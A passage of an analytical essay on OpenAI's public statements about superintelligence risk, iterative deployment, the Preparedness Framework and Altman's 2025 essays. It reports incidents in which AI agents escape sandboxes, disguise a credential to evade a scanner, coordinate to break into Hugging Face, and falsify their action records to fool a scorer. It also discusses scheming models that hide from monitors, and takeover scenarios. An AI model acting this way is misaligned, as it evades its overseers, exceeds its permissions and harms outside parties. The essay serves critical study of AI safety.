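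Brundage limited his criticism to one section of the document, and it fits that section better than the whole. Elsewhere, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and promised to work on safeguards for dangers that were still far from appearing in any released model.

Stewart argued more broadly that OpenAI dwelt on uncertainty about the dangers while relying on unproven assumptions about how things would go right. He thought a company that says its product could cause human extinction should have to show that it won't, and should wait until it has. He compared OpenAI's use of uncertainty to a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer, and to a 1997 advertisement in which the oil company Mobil said science would have better answers on global warming within a decade.

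The comparison is only partly fair. The tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence of harm, while OpenAI openly said that its technology could do irrecoverable damage. But both kept selling their products while they waited for more evidence.

Stewart's demand doesn't have to mean proving that a future system will never cause a disaster, which nobody can do. Other industries don't require certainty, but a company that wants to fly a new airliner or run a nuclear reactor must first give a regulator strong evidence that the airliner or reactor is safe. OpenAI named both industries as models for its layered safeguards, but it didn't adopt their rule that the company has to convince the regulator.

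OpenAI ended the document by asking for feedback, especially from people who disagreed with it. It did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, and its edits to the GPT-2 passage were the closest it came to replying publicly to Brundage.

### Misalignment in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework guides its "hard tradeoffs", so the framework is a better place to look for firm commitments than a list of principles. OpenAI wrote much more about misalignment in the April 2025 version than in the December 2023 version, a different trend from its other public statements.

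The first version tracked "model autonomy" as one of four categories of risk. A model would reach the Critical level if it could survive and copy itself with minimal instruction, escape from OpenAI's computers, or do AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI wrote only one sentence about making sure such a model was aligned. Before developing a model with Critical capabilities, it would need "dependable evidence" that the model would not start a Critical-level task unless explicitly told to.

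*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called that sentence extremely frustrating. It said the standard would almost be enough for safety if OpenAI met it, but that the company hadn't explained how it would collect the evidence or how strong the evidence had to be.

In the second version, OpenAI named a misaligned model that causes severe harm by itself as one of two main dangers, next to a malicious user. Harm counts as "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI listed five claims it could make to show that a model is safe enough:

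1. The model can't carry out the harmful task autonomously.
2. It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
3. It follows instructions reliably, and the instructions rule out severe harm.
4. People and other AI systems watch what it does and can stop it.
5. It lacks the access or permissions it would need.

OpenAI has to address every plausible route to severe harm that it knows of, but "one or more" of the claims can be enough for each route. The LessWrong critique described the new version as much better than the old one but still called this standard worrying, because OpenAI proposed to support the claims about values and instructions mainly with tests and records of past behavior. Good behavior in tests is weak evidence about a model that might be hiding something. Suppose a model takes a catastrophic action once in a million opportunities. Testers who watch 10,000 opportunities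 have about a 1% chance of seeing it, but over 100 million opportunities in real use it would happen about a hundred times. A scheming model could be even harder to catch, because it could wait to act until it was unlikely to be detected.

The critique's further claim that OpenAI didn't seem to be considering models that try to subvert its safeguards is too strong. To test its monitoring, OpenAI suggested training an "arbitrarily adversarial agent" and checking whether the monitors catch it, which resembles Leike's plan to build misaligned models on purpose. OpenAI also wrote that new risks may require significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized", which is almost the opposite of the attitude Brundage feared.

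The larger weakness is that the April framework clearly requires protection against misalignment in only one case, when OpenAI uses a model with High cyberattack capabilities internally at large scale. A model that reaches the High level for self-improvement, where it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a skilled engineer would, needs only better security. At the Critical level, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

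OpenAI also created "research categories", which it studies but doesn't have to measure for every major release. It added the undermining of safeguards to these, and moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy there from "model autonomy", an old category that it had tracked. OpenAI said it didn't yet understand the two autonomy risks well enough to track them fully. Mowshowitz strongly disliked the move, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was emerging rapidly and citing a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models could almost replicate themselves. OpenAI said that a model with long-range autonomy and High capabilities in any tracked category might need a report on its safeguards against misalignment, but it listed this only as a "potential response".

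## Does releasing models step by step make superintelligence safer?

OpenAI's claim in March 2025 that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" is the conclusion of an argument that the company has never written out in full. As a list of premises, it would look something like this:

1. AI becomes more capable in steps, with no great leap between one system and the next.
2. Each system is similar enough to the next one to be good evidence about it.
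3. Failures show up while they are still small.
4. The lessons from fixing them carry over to later systems.
5. So releasing each system makes the next one safer.

The conclusion follows from the four premises above only if developers also act on the failures they find, have time to do so before the next system arrives, and learn something from release that they couldn't have learned in private.

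One critic, Mowshowitz, agreed with iterative deployment for today's systems, or "at the current margins", given proper precautions. But he thought OpenAI did it mainly because it was good business, and that it was "essentially a coincidence" that it also helped safety. If he's right, releasing models step by step could later stop helping safety, and OpenAI would still have business reasons to do it.

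### The case for small steps

OpenAI's models have become more useful fairly steadily, and the improvements could come in even smaller steps. In April 2023 Greg Brockman, quoted by Willison, suggested releasing successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Users would get a series of slightly better systems instead of an occasional major upgrade, and the system just before a dangerous one would be only slightly weaker than it. Brockman also thought that "early and frequent contact with reality" would expose unnoticed errors in predictions.

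There is good evidence that AI systems share failures with their successors. One such failure is reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. About a decade ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses this example to introduce a far more serious case of reward hacking. Researchers who worried about the boat were studying a problem that later systems also had.

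The boat example gives less reason to hope that problems found early will be fixed. Developers had ten years to work on reward hacking while it was mostly harmless, and OpenAI says it invested significantly in finding and patching these tricks, but they became more complex as the models became more capable.

Safety lessons should carry over best from systems that are close to the dangerous ones. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed that OpenAI might think people could probably cope with an AI that had an IQ of 200, which would be dangerous enough to be worth studying and might even do some of the alignment research. On this reasoning, an AI with an IQ of 1,000 might be too much for anyone, so the aim should be to spend as long as possible between the two. This is a good argument for slowing down at the right moment, but it doesn't show that a company should keep releasing models at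 a steady pace.

The strongest part of OpenAI's case for gradual release may be that it gives society time to adapt, because this benefit doesn't depend on solving any technical problem. A bank that has dealt with crude imitations of its customers' voices has a reason to stop accepting voices as proof of identity before the imitations become perfect, and it can do so without understanding how the AI works.

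Alexander also described the "fire alarm" argument that an AI will sooner or later do something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, and that governments and researchers will finally respond. If so, it would be much better for this to happen five years before anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence than five months before. He was skeptical, partly because the plan relies on governments responding responsibly when they could ignore the crisis or make it worse.

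### Continuous but fast

MIRI writer Harlan Stewart pointed out that continuous progress can still be fast. He added that "predictability alone doesn't make the situation safer" if people can predict that the situation will be insane.

Even if the steps are the same size, the speed of releases matters because developers need time to learn from each system. Suppose a developer needs six months to notice a failure, understand it, and build and test a fix. If a new system comes out every year, the fix will be ready for the next one, but if one comes out every two months, three more will have been released by then.

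If a company waits longer between releases but keeps building stronger models, the gap between its private and public systems will grow, and the next release will be a bigger step for everyone outside the company. To keep the steps small, it would have to slow development too.

### An invented example

Suppose a single number could measure how capable an AI system is, and that number doubles with each release. The first release is at level 1 and the eighth is at 128. People can reliably check a system's work up to level 100.

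The first seven releases go well. The seventh system is at 64, so people can still check everything it does, and they find and fix some problems. The company now has an excellent safety record, but when it releases the eighth system, nobody can tell whether its work is any good.

Capability doubled, as it had every time before, so anyone could have predicted that it would reach 128. The company might not notice that it had passed the limit, because if the eighth system's answers looked good, it would record eight successes in a row.

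Brockman's smaller steps would help somewhat. If each release after the seventh were 10% more capable than the last, people could check four more systems, at about 70, 77, 85 and 94. The next would be at 103, barely over the limit and very similar to the last one they checked, so it would be easier to believe that it behaves well. But each later release would be further from any system people had been able to check.

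A better reply is that the limit doesn't have to stay at 100, and scalable oversight is an attempt to raise it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, which would let the safeguards improve as the models become more capable.

How much this helps depends on how fast the limit rises. If it doubled with every release, capability would never overtake it. If it started at 100 and rose by 10% with every release, it would reach about 195 by the eighth release, above the system's 128. By the ninth, it would be about 214 and the system would be at 256, so all the extra help would have made one more release safe to check.

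In practice, capability isn't a single number, and people's ability to check it wouldn't fail all at once. Still, seven good releases provide very little evidence of how quickly oversight is improving, and the safety of later releases depends on that rate.

### One chance

Nate Soares later stated his objection to Altman's draft more bluntly. He wrote that dealing with the problem of having only one chance would take much more than releasing weak systems, and that no leading AI company was on track to find what was missing.

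His objection makes sense if, at some point, somebody runs the first system that could permanently take control away from people. If the alignment methods fail on that system, there is no second attempt, however many weaker systems the company released first. Those earlier systems might have behaved well only because they had nothing to gain by behaving badly.

The natural reply is that practice can improve the odds even if it doesn't provide another chance. Altman claimed no more than that in the final wording of his post. The Apollo 11 crew, for example, could not have survived a bad landing on the Moon, but the Apollo 10 crew had flown nearly the whole route two months earlier.

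The most important difference between a system that could take over and its predecessors is that the predecessors could not. Releasing those earlier models step by step would teach developers a lot about ordinary failures, but perhaps much less about what a system does when it could get away with something.

Weaker systems might also try to escape control and fail, which would warn people before a stronger one succeeded. Such failed attempts are the best hope for learning from weaker systems, but they would help only if the systems were bad at hiding what they were doing and people were willing to stop when they saw it.

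Soares also pointed out that developers can learn a lot from existing systems without releasing anything, by making them more transparent and studying how they work inside. He thought the argument for continuous deployment looked like a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of building more capable systems.

### Where safety methods stop working

Mowshowitz expected "phase changes", points between one model and the next where the old precautions stop working or no longer fit the new dangers. His objection therefore doesn't depend on a single decisive moment. He thought it quite likely that safety methods would fail just as failures became far more dangerous, because one is a key cause of the other. An AI that plans well enough to get past its monitors can also do more once it gets past them.

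One of his examples was the moment when AI no longer needs a person's help. Suppose an AI can do nine of the ten steps in a job. A person still does the last one, so the work moves at a human pace and somebody sees all of it. Once a slightly better AI can do all ten steps, the work can go much faster and nobody is looking at it.

Mowshowitz's impression was that GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research might already count as jumps. OpenAI could answer that the world coped with all of them. That would hardly reassure him, because he thought anyone who waits for visible harm before responding to exponential progress will respond too late.

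OpenAI partly conceded this point when it cautioned that earlier lessons might not apply to future systems. In 2023, Altman called for public standards on when to stop a training run or withdraw a model. The Preparedness Framework sets some thresholds, but most concern what a model can do rather than whether people can still check it.

Mowshowitz concluded that iterative deployment can be great only if a company uses it "in part to figure out when to stop". He also thought a company could safely be more aggressive with models it could still switch off.

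### What internal use revealed

"Deployment" can mean giving a model to millions of customers or to a few employees. Customers will use it in ways nobody at the company thought of, and society will start to adapt to it. Employees can find many of the same faults under closer supervision, but society can't adapt to a model it has never seen. Evidence that limited internal use makes AI safer therefore doesn't show that public release does.

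OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is about the internal use of a model OpenAI had designed to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models would stop and go back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

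In one evaluation, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but it couldn't undo the harm, which was trivial, because other contestants had already seen the idea. Several later record-setting entries cited it.

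In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. Its reasoning and its message to the user both described what it was doing. OpenAI pointed out that each action could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behavior. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged the misses to be minor. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which OpenAI considered minor partly because the command timed out.

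OpenAI then restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since and concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

This is a strong argument for widening access slowly. The failures were small, and OpenAI stopped to fix them before letting more people use the model. But a limited number of internal users were enough to find them, which if anything weakens the case for learning through public release.

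The episode is also a reason not to rely too much on each system being similar to the last. Earlier models had seemed to respect their restrictions, but to some extent they had just given up sooner. This model also explained its own misbehavior, and OpenAI would have had a harder time with one that kept quiet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability when AI agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. The most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had left off the safeguards it described the day before the disclosure.

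OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment is mostly about the benefits and dangers of releasing models, but in this case an unreleased model had attacked another company. Withholding a model from release isn't enough to avoid such risks, and in August OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, described how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them worked together on the attack. The agents had already found a way to get the answers to their test. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them as well, and most of the attackers were looking for information that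 would help them fool it. OpenAI later found that its version of the scorer didn't make that check. Cotra had assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers, which is also what OpenAI first reported.

The failures showed up while they were small. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and later that month an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It rebuilt the affected system, which wiped the agents' message board, but the people in charge didn't know how significant the board was. The agents had a new one by 8 July, and within days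 they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

So OpenAI had about six weeks of warning. The argument failed because it leaves out a necessary step, that somebody has to act on the warning. OpenAI accepted that some early signs should have led to an earlier response. It had monitors that read its models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimated that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

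These are good reasons to think OpenAI could have prevented this incident, but weaker reasons to expect it to prevent the next one, which may look different. OpenAI also took time to understand what had happened, publishing its full report 37 days after finding that its agents were connected to the break-in. Its Preparedness Framework treats a new generation of models every four weeks as Critical. At that pace, the next generation would have arrived before the report.

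Cotra was most worried by how much worse the break-in was than the reward hacking people knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its work would pass. Her impression was that the break-in was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was picturing agents setting up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company and gradually gaining control of its work. She thought they would probably be able to set up such a presence within six months.

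Cotra's team also found that agents tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts it studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people would have been reading the same transcripts. If future agents try to deceive their overseers this way, people may no longer see failures at all, and Cotra wasn't sure they would get another warning this clear before it was too late.

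OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", so it's a fair test of Alexander's fire alarm. The response was substantial but divided. The US Senate opened an investigation, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump had agreed with China's President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. Trump also told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

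People outside OpenAI learned all this because the companies and investigators published what they knew, without anyone having to release the prototype. Prompt, honest reporting of incidents can give society part of the time to adapt that OpenAI hopes to provide by releasing models.

### Whether the lessons carried over

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also began monitoring all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run those models. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

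On 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

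OpenAI had clearly learned something from the summer, when it took almost two months to stop the agents after the first signs. In September it took less than three hours. But a model had again escaped an environment meant to contain it, and the shutdown mechanism didn't work when OpenAI needed it.

None of these models was close to superintelligence. Investigators could read what the agents had written, work out most of what they had done, and see that it was wrong. All of this happened below level 100 on the invented scale. Better monitoring at that level is valuable, but it doesn't prove that monitoring will work on a system whose actions people don't understand. The break-in also doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape, because OpenAI had turned off many of its safeguards, and some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in.

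OpenAI paused training again after the September escape. It decided to start a new run with better alignment training rather than resume training the model involved. Condon noted that this was the second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. This is fairly close to Mowshowitz's request that a company use experience with its models to decide when to stop. But both times OpenAI stopped after a model had already escaped, which is only possible when people can recover from the failure.

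## How did Sam Altman's 2025 essays describe superintelligence and its risks?

About a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman told readers of his personal blog to expect a gentle path to superintelligence. He published three essays there in the first half of 2025. None mentions extinction, and only the last discusses alignment in any detail. Altman had also written about superintelligence in 2015 and 2023, so the essays are better evidence than OpenAI's unsigned March post of how his own account of the danger changed.

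### "The Intelligence Age"

Altman had already adopted the new tone in *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, four months after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. He wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which could mean about 2030 to 2035. He expected "massive prosperity" and thought that feats like fixing the climate would become commonplace. He admitted that it would "not be an entirely positive story" and that the challenges were "extremely high-stakes", but his only example of a downside was disruption to the labor market. He also warned that people would fight wars over AI if it stayed scarce.

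Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) observed that Altman's essay didn't even argue against the fear that a superintelligence could turn on its creators. In *Can AI Really Save the Future?*, Losey, a lawyer who admires Altman, went through the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. He thought that bringing up problems darker than unemployment would have "destroyed the tone".

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI #83* that Altman assumed throughout that AI would remain a "mere tool", with all the new intelligence going towards what people want. He also reprinted a comparison by the campaigner Andrea Miotti, who put Altman's 2015 warning about the survival of humanity next to his 2024 remark that most jobs will change more slowly than people think. The rest of the 2024 essay does little to answer the criticism, though one sentence from each essay is hardly a fair sample. Altman wrote that "deep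 learning works" and that "we will solve the remaining problems", but he never said what the high-stakes challenges are.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* suggested that Altman posted on his own site because the post reflected his opinion more than OpenAI's position. By January 2025, he was using the same site to announce OpenAI's plans.

### "Reflections"

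*Reflections* is mostly about building OpenAI and the weekend in November 2023 when the board fired Altman. He spent more words thanking two friends for their help that weekend than discussing safety. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim for superintelligence, with which "we can do anything else".

In *OpenAI #10*, Mowshowitz picked out the only two sentences about safety in Altman's essay. In the first, Altman called gradual release "the best way to make an AI system safe". In the second, he said OpenAI should lead the world in safety and alignment research and guide that research with feedback from real use. Mowshowitz found the silence about everything else "deafening". Altman also mentioned "the need to act with great care" but didn't say what that care was meant to prevent.

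Altman said more about the risks in a Bloomberg interview published around the same time. He said his sense of the dangers was roughly the same as before. He expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and long-term risks that were "hard to precisely imagine and model". He thought these risks were real, but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

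Altman called gradual release the "best" way in the essay and the "only" way in the interview. The difference matters because Leike's team had focused on preparing for systems that OpenAI couldn't yet ship. Altman's interview answer rules out both that kind of work and waiting. Mowshowitz thought gradual release had probably helped safety so far, but worried that it also kept people from noticing how much was changing.

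A month earlier, Altman had said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less", as TIME reported. He expected a "long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence. If he was right, most of the danger would come during that later period, which he had just told the company to aim for.

Altman also wrote that so many colleagues had left because "teams tend to turn over as they scale." Mowshowitz accepted that some turnover was inevitable but pointed out that OpenAI had lost almost all of its senior safety researchers. One of them, Leike, had publicly said he left over compute and priorities.

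### "Three Observations"

In February, Altman made three observations about the economics of AI. The first was that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore raises intelligence by the same amount, so going from 100 units to 1,000 gains only as much as going from 1 to 10. The second was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. The third was that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more to the economy than the one before, so he saw no reason for investment to stop growing exponentially in the near future.

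If all three observations hold, progress will be steady and predictable for as long as investors keep paying. But the observations are only about how capable a system will be, so a company could forecast that perfectly and still not know what the system would do with its abilities.

Altman asked readers to imagine a software agent that could handle tasks lasting a couple of days but would need "lots of human supervision", and then to imagine a million of them. If one person could supervise ten agents, a million would need 100,000 supervisors. Companies would have a strong incentive to use other AI systems as supervisors instead. This raises the problem of scalable oversight, which Altman didn't mention.

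Altman came closest to discussing misalignment when he wrote that "there is a balance between safety and individual empowerment". He expected some safety limits to be unpopular, but thought OpenAI should lean more towards empowerment as it got closer to AGI. Many at the company expected to release more open-source models. He saw the "other likely path" as authoritarian governments using AI to control people through mass surveillance.

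This trade-off makes sense for misuse, because a model that refuses fewer requests is more useful to both honest people and criminals. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because a system that acts against its user's wishes doesn't empower the user. Altman seems to have been using "safety" to mean restrictions on what people may do with AI. In February 2023 he had warned in a single sentence about both a misaligned superintelligence and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead. Two years later, in *Three Observations*, he repeated the warning about autocracy but didn't mention misaligned superintelligence. Someone probably thought of it, since the people he thanked for reading drafts included researchers who had worked on safety at OpenAI.

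Mowshowitz called Altman's essay a "cartoon villain speech". He was angriest about the line "Technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear", which he considered a lie about the most important question there is. Altman may only have meant the road to more capable systems. Mowshowitz also took the passage about unpopular decisions to mean that Altman would press ahead against the public's wishes. That looks like a misreading, because the passage is about decisions and limits *related to safety*. His main complaint, which the text supports, was that Altman didn't acknowledge the possibility of losing control of AI, even to dismiss it.

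Altman hoped that by 2035 anyone would be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone in the world had in 2025. In *Altman blog on post-AGI world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person doubted that such a world could be stable, because human bodies are fragile and an assistant that powerful could design a virus much more easily than anyone could defend against it. The only safeguards this person could see looked "incredibly authoritarian", which was the outcome Altman wanted to avoid. Another asked what would stop a much stronger AI from taking the resources of someone with only a cheap, friendly one. A more sympathetic reader thought Altman's goal was reasonable "if you just assume alignment succeeds". Altman hadn't stated that assumption in February, but in June he made solving alignment the first step of a plan.

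### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman wrote on 10 June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can turn back. If he meant the metaphor seriously, it was already too late to decide against building superintelligence. In 2023 he had expected developers to slow down together at critical junctures, but the June essay doesn't mention slowing down.

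Altman's evidence for a takeoff was that AI had begun to help build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also wrote that AI's economic value had started a self-reinforcing build-out of the infrastructure that runs it, and he expected robots to build other robots soon. He predicted that systems capable of "novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and that year an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

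Altman discussed the main dangers near the end of the essay, which is nearly 2,000 words long. He proposed a two-step plan that began with solving the alignment problem, and he described that step in one sentence of about 70 words, more than half of them about social media.

Altman wrote that solving alignment means being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems "learn and act towards what we collectively really want over the long-term". This is a very high standard. Two months earlier, in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had been willing to rely largely on tests and records of past behavior, which can't guarantee anything. The definition is also hard to reconcile with shipping products and learning from them, because a company learns that way only when some things still go wrong.

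The word "collectively" adds another difficulty. Leike had wanted his team to work out how to align an AI with one set of values, and had left the choice of values to others. Altman's definition of alignment includes that choice. He wanted the world to start discussing "how we define collective alignment", but he put that discussion in step two. Part of that step would have to come first, because nobody can guarantee that an AI will pursue what people collectively want before anyone has decided what that means.

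The rest of step two is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Altman didn't say what would prevent a company, including his own, from keeping it to itself. He expected that "some things will go really wrong" and that society would learn and adapt. This is plausible if the superintelligence is aligned, but people may not get the chance to adapt if it isn't, so the plan depends almost entirely on step one, solving alignment. Mowshowitz summed up the plan as solving alignment and then muddling through.

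Altman still deserves credit for wanting alignment solved *before* superintelligence became cheap and common, which is a stricter condition than any in OpenAI's March post. But he didn't say what should happen if superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved. That case most needed an answer, because he thought humanity was close to building superintelligence and didn't claim to be close to aligning it.

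### Why social media feeds?

Altman also used the comparison in a tweet, quoted by jasmi.news, that called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". Feeds illustrate how software can harm people without malice while giving them what they seem to choose.

Social media feeds are a poor illustration of what OpenAI warned about in 2023. Leike had in mind AI systems that behave better when someone is testing them, lie about what they have done, or copy themselves to another company's computers. A feed does none of these things, and its owner can change it or switch it off any day. A reader who knew only Altman's example might picture a misaligned superintelligence as an addictive app.

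The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related objection. He worried most that nobody would be able to align a superintelligence with any goal, whereas the example suggests that developers can already choose the goal and have just chosen a short-sighted one. Jeffrey Ladish, another safety researcher, replied that anyone who can align an AI with people's long-term wishes can align it with *some* goal, so Altman had identified the right problem, even if he was wildly optimistic about solving it. Both points seem right, because Altman's definition covers Lifland's worry even though his example obscures it.

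Mowshowitz added that everybody knows how to make a feed serve its users better and why companies don't, but nobody knows how to do this with superintelligence, even if they want to. jasmi.news also found the example discouraging, but because people's failure to build feeds they are happy with bodes badly for alignment in general.

Altman may have chosen feeds because they resemble what he fears. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) lists among its topics why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover. In January 2023, he was also more worried in the short term about accidents than about an AI that decides to be evil.

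OpenAI launched its own feed on 30 September 2025 with Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. At the launch, Altman admitted to "some trepidation" and said it was easy to imagine everybody "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed", meaning one that had learned by trial and error how to hold their attention. He promised that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would close the service. A few days later, in *Sora update #1*, Altman (2025) wrote that with a product out, the company could "do more than just theorize", and that it would have to "somehow make money" from video.

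This promise turns the vague idea of what people want in the long term into something a company could measure. But OpenAI could keep the promise even if nearly half of the video app's users regretted using it. Altman also wrote that if people truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them do it, because it didn't want to be paternalistic.

### One smooth curve

Altman called the singularity gentle because of how exponential growth looks to people living through it. He wrote that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is smooth throughout.

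The mathematics is right. If capability doubles every year, then in any year it is 32 times what it was five years earlier and a thirty-second of what it will be five years later, so the curve looks the same in proportion from every point.

For the same reason, no one can tell from the view how close the danger is. A person living one year before the first uncontrollable system sees the same curve as a person living twenty years before it.

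Growth might not stay exponential either, because Altman expected AI to speed up AI research, which would shorten the doubling time. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the last, the tenth would take about 27 days, and any number of doublings would fit into 48 months. In practice, a shortage of chips or electricity would intervene, but life would still feel very different near the end of those four years than at the start. Altman himself suggested that researchers might one day do a decade's work in a month.

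Altman also cited recent experience as evidence. He pointed out that in 2020 it would have sounded wild to expect something close to AGI by 2025, and yet the five years had been manageable. In an anniversary essay that OpenAI published in December, he still remarked on how little daily life felt changed. This is decent evidence that people get used to new tools quickly, but very weak evidence about alignment, because a system that hid its bad behavior until it could get away with it would also give people several smooth years.

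Mowshowitz argued that the world looks strange once something is built, not when people are merely close to building it. He also disputed Altman's claim that people can adapt to "almost anything", since nobody adapts to something that kills them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had answered a similar argument the year before, in a thread reprinted in *AI #83*. "Continuous changes do not imply success at alignment," he wrote, pointing out that governments get overthrown even though physics is continuous.

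### Writing for a worried public

The economics writer James Pethokoukis was more sympathetic. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he read the June essay as a serious piece meant to persuade as well as inform. Dario Amodei had recently warned that AI could push unemployment to 20%, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. If Altman was writing for people afraid of losing their jobs, that would explain why he wrote mostly about work and told them that in the 2030s people would still love their families and "swim in lakes".

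Some criticism of Altman was also unfair. He wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear and that the safety issues still needed solving, but Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) took the essay's central thesis to be that AI is "all upside".

Pethokoukis recognized the purpose of Altman's reassurance: "Make the future feel inevitable rather than threatening, and resistance dissolves." Critics worried about the same effect, because people who feel calm are less likely to demand that a company solve alignment before it goes further. Altman could have reassured readers about work and still said what OpenAI would do if it was ready to build a superintelligence but didn't yet know how to align it.

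## How did OpenAI describe catastrophic risk from November 2025 on?

Five months after "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI partly addressed what to do with a superintelligence that nobody knows how to align, a question Altman had skipped. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that obviously nobody should deploy a superintelligence "without being able to robustly align and control" it.

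This rule ends one short paragraph of warning in a mostly optimistic post. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, while daily life would still feel "surprisingly constant". It also estimated that the cost of a given level of AI had been falling about fortyfold a year, up from the tenfold Altman had given in February. Over three years, AI would become 64,000 times cheaper at the new rate, compared with a thousand times at the old one. OpenAI admitted that it did "not know how to think about" systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries.

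OpenAI said it treated the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic". Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) called this one of the company's starkest warnings yet. The warning was starker than anything in Altman's 2025 essays but milder than Leike and Sutskever's 2023 warning about extinction, since people can recover from some catastrophes. OpenAI didn't explain what would cause the catastrophe, though its demand for alignment and control suggests it had misalignment in mind.

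OpenAI then suggested that research on safety and alignment could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as it got closer to recursive self-improvement. In February 2023, Altman had thought developers would probably need to slow down together at critical junctures. OpenAI now left open whether a slowdown would be needed, but it named the approach to recursive self-improvement as a point when the question would arise. It didn't say who would decide or what evidence would settle the question. The most relevant evidence would come from systems that could almost improve themselves, so it would arrive late.

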